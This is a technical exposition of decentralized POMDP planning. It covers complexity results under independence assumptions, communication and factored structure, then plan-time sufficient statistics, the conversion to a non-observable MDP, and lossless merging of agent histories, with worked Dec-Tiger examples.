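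For rewards, let x₁ and y₁ be any two combinations of local state and action for agent 1, and x₂ and y₂ any two for agent 2. The rewards add up exactly when

> R(x₁, x₂) − R(x₁, y₂) − R(y₁, x₂) + R(y₁, y₂) = 0

for every choice. Oliehoek and Amato allow a looser condition, in which R is any non-decreasing function of the local rewards, and write that maximising the local rewards then maximises the team's reward. This can fail over several stages. Suppose each of two robots has battery for one job, and the team's reward at each stage is the smaller of their local rewards. Robot 1 earns 1 for working at the first stage or 1.1 at the second, and robot 2 earns the reverse. If each maximises its own reward, they work at different stages and the team gets nothing, whereas working together at either stage is worth 1. Sums avoid this problem.

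Dec-Tiger fails all three tests. The only way to divide its two states between the agents is to give one agent the tiger's position and the other a constant. The transitions are then not independent because either agent can reset the tiger by opening a door, and the observations are not independent because both agents hear the tiger. The rewards are not a sum of one term per agent. If they were, R(listen, listen) − R(listen, open left) − R(open left, listen) + R(open left, open left) would be 0, but with the tiger on the left it is −2 + 101 + 101 − 50 = 150.

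### How independence lowers the complexity

The main results concern Dec-MDPs, where the agents' combined observations determine the state. If all three conditions hold, the problem splits into separate MDPs, one for each agent to solve, and is P-complete.

If only the transitions and observations are independent, the agents still have to coordinate, as the two robots must to meet. Each robot knows its own position exactly, though, and its partner's actions don't affect what it sees. Its belief about its partner's position therefore depends only on the partner's policy and the current stage. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that a robot can forget its past, so its policy is a table that maps position and stage to an action.

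On a grid with 64 cells and a horizon of 10, a table with one action for each cell and time step has 640 entries, while a tree over all sequences of observed positions has about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ nodes. Two such tables are small enough for a computer to check in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is NP-complete because choosing two tables that work well together is NP-hard, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed for two people who each make a single decision.

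Goldman and Zilberstein assume a known initial state. If the robots' starting positions are random and correlated, each robot can infer something about its partner's starting position from its own. Adding each robot's starting position to its local state accounts for this, and the table stays polynomial in size.

Every other combination of the three conditions leaves the Dec-MDP NEXP-complete. If one robot can see the other's flashlight, its past observations carry information about its partner, and the partner can use the light to signal. If both robots can push the same obstacle, a robot can learn from its own movements what the other did. In both cases, a robot's history matters again. Allen and Zilberstein found in *Complexity of Decentralized Control* that very small relaxations of the independence assumptions make the problem as complex as the general case.

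Without joint observability, a team whose transitions, observations and rewards are all independent splits into separate POMDPs, which are PSPACE-complete. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether independent transitions and observations alone make a Dec-POMDP easier than NEXP.

### Goal-oriented problems

In a goal-oriented Dec-MDP, every action has a negative reward, and the team earns an additional reward if it is in a goal state when the horizon ends. Goals alone do not make the problem easier, since Goldman and Zilberstein add a goal state to the tiling construction and the problem remains NEXP-complete.

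Goals do make the problem easier when transitions and observations are independent and all actions cost the same, except that an agent may wait for free once it has reached its part of a goal. With a single goal, such as both robots reaching a lander, each robot plans its own quickest route, and Goldman and Zilberstein conclude that the problem is P-complete. With several possible meeting places, the planner computes a pair of routes for each place and keeps the best pair. That pair is optimal if neither robot gains by changing its destination on the way, for example after slipping towards another meeting place. Goldman and Zilberstein express this condition as inequalities over the local states each robot can reach.

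Their proof for a single goal treats the lowest-cost route as the best one, but with a deadline another route can be better. Suppose the horizon is 10, each move costs 1, and the team earns 100 if both robots arrive. A risky route takes two moves with probability 0.9 and otherwise uses all ten and misses the deadline, for an average cost of 2.8. A safe route always takes six moves. If the partner is certain to arrive, the risky route is worth 90 − 2.8 = 87.2 and the safe one 94. If the partner arrives with probability only 0.2, the risky route is worth 15.2 and the safe one 14. The right choice depends on the partner's policy, so the robots can't plan separately. They can when the lowest-cost route is also the one most likely to arrive in time.

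### Deterministic dynamics

In some Dec-POMDPs, only the initial state is random, and the current state and joint action determine the next state and joint observation. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (You, Schutz and colleagues, 2026) studies this class. In one of its benchmarks, two robots cross a road network without knowing which roads are blocked. In another, they collect boxes whose positions they don't know.

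You et al. point out that the number of possible joint histories still grows exponentially. But under any one joint policy, each initial state produces exactly one run, so at each stage an agent has at most as many histories as there are initial states. A policy that covers only those histories is a short certificate that a computer can check by simulating one run per initial state. This puts the problem in NP when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. It is NP-complete because the one-shot problem of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis can be written in this form.

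IDPP, a solver by You and colleagues, improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed, until the joint policy's value stops improving. With the others fixed, the agent faces a deterministic POMDP, for which fast solvers exist. The final joint policy is an equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the value by changing its policy alone, but changing several policies together might. To start, IDPP plans for each agent as if its partner could see the whole state. The table compares IDPP's average returns with those of MCJESP, an earlier solver that also improves one agent at a time but uses random simulation.

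| Problem | States | Starting plan | MCJESP | IDPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road network, 9 junctions | about 2,600 | 682 | 874 | 913 |
| Road network, 25 junctions | over 10 million | 517 | 531 | 873 |
| Box collecting, 5 × 5 grid | about 2.8 million | 186 | 237 | 316 |

On the larger road network, IDPP took about 28 minutes and MCJESP took 69. On the smallest, a solver that computes each agent's best response more exactly did slightly better than IDPP, scoring 918, but it took 24 seconds instead of 2 and failed on the larger networks. All the instances had two agents, so the experiments test IDPP with many states but not with many agents.

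### Sharing information

A problem's class also depends on what the agents can tell each other while they act. If communication is free and instant, a Dec-MDP becomes an ordinary MDP, which is P-complete, and a Dec-POMDP becomes an MPOMDP, which is PSPACE-complete.

Delay can remove much of the benefit. These are the best values for Dec-Tiger when the agents share their growls:

| Sharing | 2 stages | 3 stages |
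|---|---|---|
| None | −4.00 | 5.19 |
| One stage late | −4.00 | 8.82 |
| Immediate | 10.82 | 13.02 |

With immediate sharing, a two-stage team listens once, then opens the same door if the two growls agree and listens again if they don't. With a delay of one stage, each agent learns its partner's growl only after the last action, too late to use it. With the same delay, a three-stage team can use the first pair of growls at the last stage. In an h-stage problem, a delay of h − 1 stages is the same as no sharing, so a solver that handles any delay must also solve the full NEXP-complete problem.

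Goldman and Zilberstein analyse messages that reduce the team's reward. The penalty may be so large that sending is never worthwhile, so allowing these messages can't lower the worst-case complexity. General Dec-MDPs remain NEXP-complete, and those with independent transitions and observations remain NP-complete. In two-stage Dec-Tiger, it is worthwhile for the agents to tell each other once what they heard if the penalty is at most 14.82.

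They also show that in a Dec-MDP where agents exchange messages simultaneously and every message has the same communication cost, agents need only send their latest observation. If the costs differ, a robot may do better to send just one coordinate of its position.

The classes so far compare as follows, for horizons shorter than the number of states:

| Problem | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions, observations and rewards | P-complete |
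| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, with or without paid messages | NP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with any other combination | NEXP-complete |
| Goal-oriented Dec-MDP with no independence | NEXP-complete |
| Goal-oriented Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, equal costs, and no gain from changing goals | P-complete, if the quickest routes are also the most reliable |
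| Dec-POMDP with independent transitions, observations and rewards | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP with independent transitions and observations | left open by Goldman and Zilberstein |
| Deterministic Dec-POMDP | NP-complete |
| Dec-POMDP whose agents observe nothing useful | NP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with free, instant sharing | P-complete |
| Dec-POMDP with free, instant sharing (MPOMDP) | PSPACE-complete |
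| Dec-POMDP with paid messages | NEXP-complete |

### Contact that comes and goes

Agents can often communicate only in certain places or at certain times. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) models this by giving each agent a random waiting time until it is next in contact. Agents in contact pool their histories on a shared blackboard and follow a common policy, while the others act on their own memory. The waiting time can depend on the state and the joint action, so an agent can move to regain contact.

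Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that their model is NEXP-complete. They also describe it as equivalent to an MPOMDP, but their conversion puts whole action-observation histories into the observations. The conversion preserves policy values but enlarges the problem, so it does not reduce the complexity to PSPACE.

Their exact solver extends small-step search, which chooses an action for one agent and one history at a time, and uses single-agent planning for the stages when the agents are in contact. They tested it on modified versions of four standard benchmarks and a new one in which an aircraft and a ship evacuate a patient. These are some of the optimal values:

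| Problem | Stages | No contact | Occasional contact | Constant contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Mars rovers, contact at survey sites | 5 | 13.27 | 13.27 | 14.39 |
| Mars rovers, contact at drill sites | 5 | 13.27 | 14.39 | 14.39 |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

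In Dec-Tiger, the agents share their histories with probability 0.75 whenever both listen. The paper's appendix also gives 0.75 as the accuracy of listening, but this looks like a misprint, because the values without contact match those of the standard problem, where the accuracy is 0.85. The Mars results show how a designer could use the model to decide where to put radio beacons. The two rovers must drill at the same time, so over five stages, contact at drill sites raises the expected reward as much as constant contact does, while contact at survey sites does not raise it.

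Occasional contact can also shorten or lengthen the solving time. Ten-stage Dec-Tiger took 271 seconds without contact and less than a second with it. The six-stage Mars problem took 4 seconds without contact and 143 seconds with contact at survey sites.

### Many agents with local interactions

In a large team, each agent usually affects only a few others directly. A factored Dec-POMDP represents this by splitting the state into variables and the reward into a sum of terms, each involving a few agents. A coordination graph links agents that share a reward term.

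Ten sensors in a row, each with three actions, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions for a single decision. If each neighbouring pair shares a reward, a planner can avoid listing them all. It starts at one end, works out the first sensor's best action for each action of the second, replaces the first sensor with this small table, and moves on. Each of the nine pairs needs nine evaluations, 81 in total. Goldman and Zilberstein note that the computation such methods need grows exponentially with the width of the graph, which is roughly how many agents the planner must consider at once, rather than with the number of agents.

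Interactions tend to spread over time. If fire can move from one house to the next, a firefighter's action eventually affects houses, and therefore colleagues, further along the street. Networked distributed POMDPs, often used for sensor networks, rule this out. The sensors don't affect the target they track or each other's observations, so only neighbours need to coordinate. Factored models in general are no easier than Dec-POMDPs in the worst case, since a graph with two agents and one link can represent any two-agent Dec-POMDP.

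Transfer planning, which Oliehoek, Shimon Whiteson and Matthijs Spaan proposed in 2013, solves a separate small problem for each part of the reward, containing only the agents involved. The planner uses the values of these small problems to estimate how much each action is worth in the long run. It then goes through the full problem stage by stage, choosing the actions that maximise the sum of the estimates over the coordination graph. For twenty identical sensors in a row, it may need to solve only one two-agent problem. Oliehoek and his colleagues reported solutions for hundreds of agents. However, because the small problems leave out the rest of the team, the method does not guarantee how close the result is to the optimum.

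Agents may also interact in only a few ways. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, study agents with independent transitions whose histories are linked only through a structured team reward. Two rovers, for example, may gain less if both collect the same sample. The partner's policy then affects a rover's best policy only through the probability that the partner collects that sample, so the planner needs to compare only the policies that are best for some value of this probability. Allen, Petrik and Zilberstein, in *Interaction Structure and Dimensionality Reduction in Decentralized MDPs*, bound how hard a problem can be, given the type and number of its interactions.

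Influence-based abstraction, which Oliehoek, Stefan Witwicki and Leslie Kaelbling developed in a general form, extends this idea to transitions. Suppose robot 1 must deliver a parcel while robot 2 clears a blocked corridor. Robot 1 can wait until the corridor is clear and then cross it in one stage, or take a four-stage detour. If robot 2 clears the corridor with probability 0.5 at each stage, waiting and crossing takes 2 + 1 = 3 stages on average, so robot 1 should wait. If the probability is 0.25, waiting and crossing takes 4 + 1 = 5 stages on average, so robot 1 should take the detour.

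Robot 2 may have millions of policies, but robot 1 needs to know only the chance that the corridor becomes clear at each stage. These probabilities are robot 2's influence on robot 1, and policies with the same influence are interchangeable to robot 1. The planner can therefore search over influences instead of policies without losing solution quality. However, if robot 2 reacts to what robot 1 does, the probabilities depend on robot 1's history, so the description of the influence can be long, and computing it can be as hard as solving the original problem.

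### Interchangeable agents

Karabulut and Braun consider teams with a few groups of identical agents. The agents in a group have the same actions and observations, and swapping two of them changes nothing in the transition, reward or observation tables. The planner needs to know only how many agents in each group take each action. A group of twelve agents with two actions each has 4,096 joint actions but only 13 possible counts.

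Counting actions and observations shrinks the model, but an earlier attempt to build policies from these counts increased the number of policies, because an agent that observes counts has many more possible histories than one that observes its own signal. Karabulut and Braun therefore keep individual actions and observations and count how many agents follow each policy. With two actions, two observations and two stages, an agent has 8 possible policies. Twelve agents have about 69 billion joint policies, but there are only 50,388 ways to divide them among the eight policies. Identical agents can still follow different policies.

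Karabulut and Braun prove that the size of the model, the number of possible policy counts and the running time of their dynamic programming method all grow polynomially with the number of agents when the numbers of groups, actions and observations and the horizon are fixed. The exponent can be large, however. With a third stage, each agent has 128 policies, and twelve agents have about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible counts. In Dec-Tiger, counting reduces the 729 two-stage joint policies only to 378, and Karabulut and Braun conclude that the method is worthwhile only for large teams.

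### When the independence is not there

A designer may still split a problem that fails the tests above, because the separate problems are much easier to solve. The designer can measure the error this introduces by comparing the sum of the values that the separate models predict with the value of the same policies evaluated together on the full model.

Dec-Tiger's joint reward is nearly the sum of individual rewards. Giving each agent −1 for listening, 10 for opening the treasure door and −100 for opening the tiger's door reproduces every joint reward except two. When both agents open the tiger's door, the sum is −200 but the actual reward is −50, and when they open different doors, the sum is −90 but the actual reward is −100. Over three stages, each agent's best separate plan is to listen twice and then open a door if it heard the growl from the same side both times. The total expected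 reward of these plans is 5.44 under the separate models and 5.19 under the full model, where the joint policy happens to be optimal.

If the penalty for opening different doors is 500 instead of 100, solving the separate models still gives the same policies and a predicted value of 5.44, because those models do not include the penalty. In the full model, these policies are worth −7.81, which is worse than listening at every stage (−6).

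Dependent transitions cause a different error. Suppose an agent listens for four stages and hears left, right, left and left, and its partner opens a door at the third stage. An agent that plans as if it were alone treats all four growls as evidence, believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97, and expects a team reward of 5.68 from opening the right door while its partner listens. But the tiger moved at the third stage, so the true probability is 0.85 and the expected reward is −7.5.

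The starting plans of You and colleagues score lower than their final ones for a similar reason, since each agent's starting plan is based on an overestimate of what its partner can see.

Correctly predicting the value of a set of plans does not prove that the plans are good. In the box-pushing benchmark, a small box is worth 10 and a large one 100, but both robots are needed to move the large one. Robots that plan separately never try to push it, so they miss the biggest reward in the problem, even though their predicted value can be exactly right.

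## Replacing past policies with a distribution over states and histories

If a problem has none of these structures, the planner must choose all the agents' policies together. In three-stage Dec-Tiger, exhaustive search evaluates all 4,782,969 joint policies separately and repeats much of the work, because different early choices often leave the team in the same position. A planner that can detect when this happens needs to work out the best way to continue from each position only once, but to detect it, the planner needs an exact description of the team's position partway through a policy.

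### Choosing one stage at a time

A joint policy is a sequence of joint decision rules, one for each stage. Stages are numbered from 0, and δ denotes a joint decision rule, which consists of one rule per agent. An agent's rule gives an action for every observation history the agent could have at that stage. A Dec-Tiger agent has one possible history at stage 0, two at stage 1 and four at stage 2. With three actions available, it has 3, 9 and 81 possible rules at these stages, and the two agents have 9, 81 and 6,561 joint rules. The product of these last three numbers is the number of three-stage joint policies.

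The planner can choose the rules in order. Let φ be a partial joint policy, which contains the rules for all stages before stage t. Oliehoek and Amato treat φ as the state of a new decision problem and δ as the action. Choosing δ leads with certainty to a longer partial policy, φ followed by δ. The reward for this choice is the team's expected reward at stage t:

> r(φ, δ) = Σ Pr(s, ō | b₀, φ) · R(s, δ(ō)), summed over all states s and joint observation histories ō.

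The new problem is an ordinary MDP whose only agent is the planner. Its name is the plan-time MDP, and its optimal values satisfy

> V(φ) = max over δ of [ r(φ, δ) + V(φ followed by δ) ],

without the second term at the last stage. The value of the empty partial policy is the best value that any joint policy can achieve.

The planner needs only the state and the joint history to value a fixed joint policy, but here V depends on the whole partial policy, because the earlier decision rules determine how informative the growls are.

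The equation is correct but saves almost no computation, because every partial policy is a separate state. Oliehoek pointed out in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs* (2013) that even a fast way of choosing the last rule would gain at most one stage over brute force. The paper replaces φ with a statistic that many partial policies share.

### Two positions instead of nine

Dec-Tiger has nine partial policies after the first stage, one for each joint action. For each of them, the planner can compute the probability of every combination of tiger position and growls at stage 1. These probabilities make up the plan-time statistic:

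> σ(s, ō) = Pr(s, ō | b₀, φ).

The nine partial policies produce only two different statistics:

| First joint action | Tiger | Both hear left | Agent 1 left, agent 2 right | Agent 1 right, agent 2 left | Both hear right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both listen | left | 0.36125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.01125 |
| Both listen | right | 0.01125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.36125 |
| Any other | left | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
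| Any other | right | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The first entry is the probability that the tiger starts on the left, 0.5, times the probability that both agents hear it correctly, 0.7225. The other eight joint actions all open at least one door, which resets the problem and makes all eight combinations of tiger position and observations equally likely.

Those eight joint actions differ only in their expected reward at stage 0, which is −15 if both agents open the same door, −46 if one opens a door while the other listens, and −100 if they open different doors. Any given continuation has the same value after all eight, so the planner can keep one of the two joint actions worth −15 and discard the other seven without considering how they might continue.

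### Why the statistic is enough

The planner can discard φ if σ answers two questions for every joint rule δ: what reward the team can expect now, and what the next statistic will be. The reward is simple, because σ contains exactly the probabilities in the formula for r(φ, δ):

> r(σ, δ) = Σ σ(s, ō) · R(s, δ(ō)).

For the next statistic, suppose the team reaches state s′ with joint history ō·o. It must have been in some state s with history ō, and it then took the joint action a = δ(ō). The Markov property makes the probability of the step depend only on s and a, so

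> σ′(s′, ō·o) = Σ σ(s, ō) · Pr(s′ | s, a) · Pr(o | a, s′), summed over all states s.

The older rules in φ appear in neither formula. The rest of the proof works backwards. At the last stage, the best achievable value is the highest r(σ, δ), which depends on φ only through σ. Now suppose that the same holds at stage t + 1. At stage t, each δ gives a reward and a next statistic that depend only on σ and δ, and the best value after that depends only on the next statistic. The best value at stage t therefore depends only on σ too. The optimality equation becomes

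> V(σ) = max over δ of [ r(σ, δ) + V(σ′) ],

where σ′ is the statistic that follows from σ and δ, and the last stage again has no second term. The recursion starts from b₀.

In three-stage Dec-Tiger, listening together at stage 0 gives a reward of −2 and leads to a statistic with value 7.19, for a total of 5.19. Opening a door together gives a reward of −15 and leads to the uniform statistic. From there the team can do no better than in a new two-stage problem, which has value −4, so the total is −19.

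*Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) defines an information state as a summary that can replace a decision maker's full record. The decision maker must be able to compute it from what it knows, and together with the current action it must predict the reward and its own next value as well as the full record would. The plan-time statistic meets these conditions for the planner, who knows b₀ and φ. An individual agent generally has no summary that meets them whatever its partners do.

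### Leaving out the actions

Oliehoek defines two versions of the statistic. One, for policies that may randomise, is a distribution over joint action-observation histories. It needs no separate entry for the state, because the joint history determines the probability of each state by Bayes' rule. But this version does not merge any deterministic policies, because the histories include the actions. In Dec-Tiger, the nine possible first joint actions would have nine different statistics.

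The distribution used above leaves out past actions, so it has to include the state. Observations alone aren't enough to infer the state, since a growl from the left is evidence about the tiger's position only if both agents were listening. Leaving out the actions loses nothing needed for planning, because future rewards depend on the current state and the agents' future actions, which their deterministic rules choose from observations alone.

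How much the planner saves depends on the problem. Oliehoek counted the partial policies and the distinct statistics for six benchmarks:

| Problem | After 1 stage | After 2 stages | After 3 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 9 → 2 | 729 → 20 | 4,782,969 → 4,520 |
| Hotel | 9 → 1 | 59,049 → 4 | ran out of time |
| Small grid | 25 → 16 | 15,625 → 4,096 | ran out of memory |
| Recycling robots | 9 → 9 | 729 → 441 | ran out of memory |
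| Broadcast channel | 4 → 4 | 64 → 56 | 16,384 → about 11,600 |
| Firefighting | 9 → 9 | 729 → 729 | ran out of memory |

The Dec-Tiger counts follow from the way the problem resets. The next statistic depends on when both agents listen, but not on which doors they open. At stage 1, an agent can listen after a left growl, after a right growl, after either or after neither. If either agent never listens, the problem always resets. Otherwise there are 3 × 3 = 9 patterns of listening. Each of the two statistics at stage 1 therefore has ten possible next statistics, which makes 20 in all. At stage 2, each agent has four histories, so each of the 20 has 15 × 15 + 1 = 226 possible next statistics, which makes 4,520.

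In the firefighting problem, every partial policy has its own statistic, so replacing policies with statistics doesn't reduce the planner's work. Merging an agent's histories reduces work in a different way, and Oliehoek notes that the problems where merging works best, such as recycling robots and the broadcast channel, are not the ones where the statistics give the biggest reductions.

### A single decision maker who sees nothing

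The statistic is a probability distribution that changes with each choice, much like the belief of an agent in a POMDP. Oliehoek and Amato (2014), in *Dec-POMDPs as Non-Observable MDPs*, make the connection exact. They convert a Dec-POMDP into a non-observable MDP (NOMDP), a POMDP whose single decision maker receives no information while it acts. Its components are:

- States: all pairs (s, ō) of a state and a joint observation history.
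- Actions: the joint decision rules δ for the current stage.
- Transitions: from (s, ō), rule δ leads to (s′, ō·o) with probability Pr(s′ | s, a) · Pr(o | a, s′), where a = δ(ō). All other transitions have probability 0.
- Rewards: R(s, δ(ō)).
- Observations: a single "null" observation, which the decision maker always receives.
- Horizon: h, as in the original problem.
- Initial distribution: b₀(s) for each pair of a state s and the empty history.

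The decision maker is the planner, which finishes before the agents start and so never learns which pair (s, ō) a run has reached. Its belief about the pair after t choices is the plan-time statistic. Because the planner receives no observations, this belief changes deterministically, and a solution is a fixed sequence of joint decision rules. That sequence is also a joint policy for the original team, with the same value.

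The requirement that agents act separately now limits which actions the planner can choose. At stage 1 of Dec-Tiger there are four joint histories and nine joint actions, so there are 9⁴ = 6,561 ways to assign a joint action to each joint history. Only 81 of them consist of a separate rule for each agent. If the planner could use every assignment at every stage, it would be solving the MPOMDP, in which agents share their observations.

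### The shape of the value function

Suppose Dec-Tiger has a single stage and the tiger is on the left with probability p. The expected reward is −2 if both agents listen, 70p − 50 if both open the right door, and 20 − 70p if both open the left door. The other six joint actions are never best. The optimal value is therefore the maximum of three linear functions of p. It is −2 when p is between about 0.31 and 0.69, and rises to 20 at p = 0 and p = 1.

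Such a function is piecewise linear, because it consists of straight segments, and convex, because a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The optimal value has this shape at every stage. To see why, fix the joint rules from stage t to the end. The recursion for valuing a joint policy gives a number v(s, ō) for each state and joint history, and the expected value of the remaining stages is

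> Σ σ(s, ō) · v(s, ō).

This is linear in σ, since changing the statistic changes the weights but not the numbers v(s, ō). There are finitely many ways to choose the remaining rules, and V(σ) is the highest of the resulting linear functions. Oliehoek and Amato prove the result one stage at a time. They take each list of numbers v for stage t + 1 and each joint rule δ, and form a new list for stage t:

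> v_new(s, ō) = R(s, a) + Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · Pr(o | a, s′) · v(s′, ō·o), where a = δ(ō).

The sum runs over all next states s′ and joint observations o.

Once a planner has computed such a list, it can evaluate that continuation from any statistic. In two-stage Dec-Tiger, consider the last-stage rule in which each agent opens the door away from the growl it heard. Its list has 20 where both agents heard the tiger correctly, −50 where both heard it on the wrong side, and −100 where they disagreed. Weighting these values by the statistic for listening gives −12.175, and weighting them by the uniform statistic gives −57.5. If both agents always heard correctly, the result would be 20. Each result is a lower bound on the optimal value at its statistic, because the team could always use this rule.

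Because the optimal value function is convex, the optimal value at a mixture of two statistics is at most the same mixture of their optimal values. For example, a planner with upper bounds of 10 at one statistic and 4 at another can use 7 as an upper bound halfway between them.

POMDP solvers use this same shape to extend results from a few beliefs to all others. *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, by Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, uses it to apply a POMDP algorithm directly to Dec-POMDPs.

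The shape also limits the error from treating two similar statistics as the same. Let d be the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one statistic into the other. With k stages left, their optimal values differ by at most

> d · k · (R_max − R_min).

For the two Dec-Tiger statistics, d is 0.4725, so with one stage left the bound is 0.4725 × 121, or about 57. The optimal value at both is −2. The bound is useful only when d is very small.

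### What the planner still has to compute

Oliehoek and Amato write that the conversion is exact but "does not immediately make the problem easier to solve". In Dec-Tiger, the quantities involved grow as follows:

| Stage | Numbers in the statistic | Distinct statistics | Joint decision rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 81 |
| 2 | 32 | 20 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 128 | 4,520 | about 43 million |
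| 4 | 512 | about 294 million | about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |

The statistic has one entry for each state and joint history, so its size grows exponentially with the stage, while the number of joint rules grows doubly exponentially. For the four-stage problem, a planner that tried every rule at every statistic would need about 1.9 × 10¹¹ evaluations at the last stage. At a million evaluations per second, this would take a little over two days, compared with six and a half years for exhaustive search. The same planner would take about 17 billion years on the five-stage problem.

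Problems without useful observations (NOMDPs) are only NP-complete, but that complexity is relative to the size of the NOMDP, which is much larger than the Dec-POMDP it came from.

In a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, agents can ignore their past actions and observations, so the statistic reduces to a distribution over states. For two robots on a grid with 64 cells, this distribution has 4,096 probabilities at every stage.

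The agents can't replace their histories with the statistic σ while they act. The statistic depends only on the model and the joint policy, so it is the same whatever they observe. In Dec-Tiger, an agent that knows σ still needs the growls it has heard to look up its action.

### Several routes to the same idea

Oliehoek and Amato trace the reformulation to Hans Witsenhausen's 1973 paper on a standard form for sequential control problems. Control theorists call this reformulation the designer's approach, because a designer who knows the model but sees none of the observations chooses the rules for all the controllers, stage by stage.

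Researchers in artificial intelligence reached this idea through search algorithms. Multi-agent A*, which Daniel Szer, François Charpillet and Zilberstein published in 2005, extends partial joint policies one stage at a time. Oliehoek later interpreted its search tree as an MDP, called the plan-time MDP, and replaced the partial policies with distributions over states and histories.

Dibangoye and colleagues independently found a similar statistic and presented it at the same 2013 conference. They call it the occupancy state, and the resulting problem the occupancy MDP. Their statistic covers states together with action-observation histories, so it distinguishes partial policies that Oliehoek's smaller statistic merges. However, their paper proves that the value function is piecewise linear and convex and presents a solver that uses this property. Oliehoek's paper leaves open whether the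 smaller statistic would improve such solvers. Oliehoek and Amato's 2014 report proves the same property for the smaller statistic.

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, developed a more general version for agents that share some of their information. They imagine a coordinator who sees only the information that all the agents have. At each stage, the coordinator gives every agent a prescription, which is a rule that maps the agent's private information to an action. The agents don't need an actual coordinator, because each can work out the prescriptions from the shared information.

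In their smallest example, two agents each act once. Both see a common signal, and each also sees a private one. Every signal and action has two possible values, so each agent has 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator who has seen the common signal has only 16 pairs of prescriptions to compare, or 32 across both values of the signal.

The saving grows over time. If Dec-Tiger agents learn each other's growls one stage late, only the latest growl is private. From stage 1 on, the coordinator chooses among 81 pairs of prescriptions, however long the horizon, and its belief always has eight entries. The coordinator's problem is then a POMDP whose observations are the newly shared growls. If the agents share nothing, the coordinator observes nothing, and its belief is an unconditional distribution over the state and the agents' memories. This distribution is the plan-time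 statistic if each agent remembers all its observations. Nayyar and colleagues' proof requires that the shared information never shrinks. If the agents could forget part of it, the coordinator could no longer update its belief from one stage to the next.

MacDermed and Isbell (2013), in *Point Based Value Iteration with Optimal Belief Compression for Dec-POMDPs*, give each agent a fixed number of memory states, which they call beliefs, instead of an ever-longer history. This keeps the distribution over states and memory states the same size at every stage, so the conversion also works when the horizon is infinite. The number of decision rules is still exponential in the number of memory states, and the amount of memory limits how good the solution can be.

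## Merging histories that call for the same action

The plan-time statistic lets a planner recognise partial policies that leave the team in the same position, but the planner still has to choose a joint decision rule for that position. At stage 2 of Dec-Tiger it has 6,561 to choose from, and some of the differences between them are pointless. An agent that listens twice and hears the tiger once on each side learns the same thing whichever side comes first, so the planner can merge "left, right" and "right, left" into one history and choose a single action for both.

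### The test for merging

Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan introduced an exact test in 2009. Suppose that the planner has fixed a partial joint policy φ, and let x and y be two histories that agent i could have at the current stage. They are equivalent if

> Pr(s, ō₋ᵢ | x, φ, b₀) = Pr(s, ō₋ᵢ | y, φ, b₀)

for every state s and every combination ō₋ᵢ of the other agents' histories. The planner can read these probabilities off the plan-time statistic. It takes the entries in which agent i has history x and divides them by their sum.

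The table gives the distributions for one Dec-Tiger agent after both agents have listened twice:

| Tiger | Partner heard | Own history: left, left | left, right | right, left | right, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | left, left | 0.701 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.022 |
| Left | one of each (either order, each) | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.004 |
| Left | right, right | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
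| Right | left, left | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Right | one of each (either order, each) | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.124 |
| Right | right, right | 0.022 | 0.361 | 0.361 | 0.701 |

The two middle columns are identical, so those histories merge and each agent has three left. This reduces each agent's possible rules for this stage from 81 to 27, and the team's joint rules from 6,561 to 729.

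### Why merging loses nothing

Suppose x and y are equivalent for agent 1, and fix any complete policy for agent 2 that starts with the rules in φ. Agent 2's history then determines its plan for the rest of the run. Since x and y give the same distribution over states and agent 2's histories, they also give the same distribution over states and agent 2's remaining plans. That distribution determines the expected reward of any plan agent 1 might follow next. Every plan for agent 1 therefore has the same expected reward after x as after y, so a plan that is best after one is best after the other.

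If an optimal joint policy gives agent 1 different plans after x and y, copying the plan for x to y leaves the value unchanged. The planner can repeat this for every equivalent pair and every agent, working forward from the first stage. Equivalence at a stage depends only on the rules for earlier stages, so later copying does not undo earlier copying. The result is an optimal joint policy that treats all equivalent histories alike.

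Oliehoek and colleagues point out that the test is sufficient but not necessary. If both Dec-Tiger agents listen once and then open the right-hand door whatever they heard, the problem resets and the first growl no longer matters. But the probability that its partner heard left is 0.745 for an agent that heard left and 0.255 for one that heard right, so the two histories fail the test even though merging them would be safe. Merging is safe because, for each combination of old growls, the team would be following some joint policy for a fresh problem, and none of these is worth more than the best one, which the agents can follow without remembering the growls.

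The test keeps these histories separate because it allows a merge only when the same plan is best against every policy the partner might follow. If the partner based its next action on its old growl, the agent would do better to take its own old growl into account.

### Extending merged histories one stage at a time

The number of histories grows exponentially with the stage, so testing every pair at a late stage would be impractical. The planner can avoid this because equivalence carries forward. If x and y are equivalent and the agent then takes the same action and receives the same observation after each, the two longer histories are also equivalent, whatever rule the other agents use. This is because the next distribution depends only on the current one, the model and the actions, which are the same in both cases.

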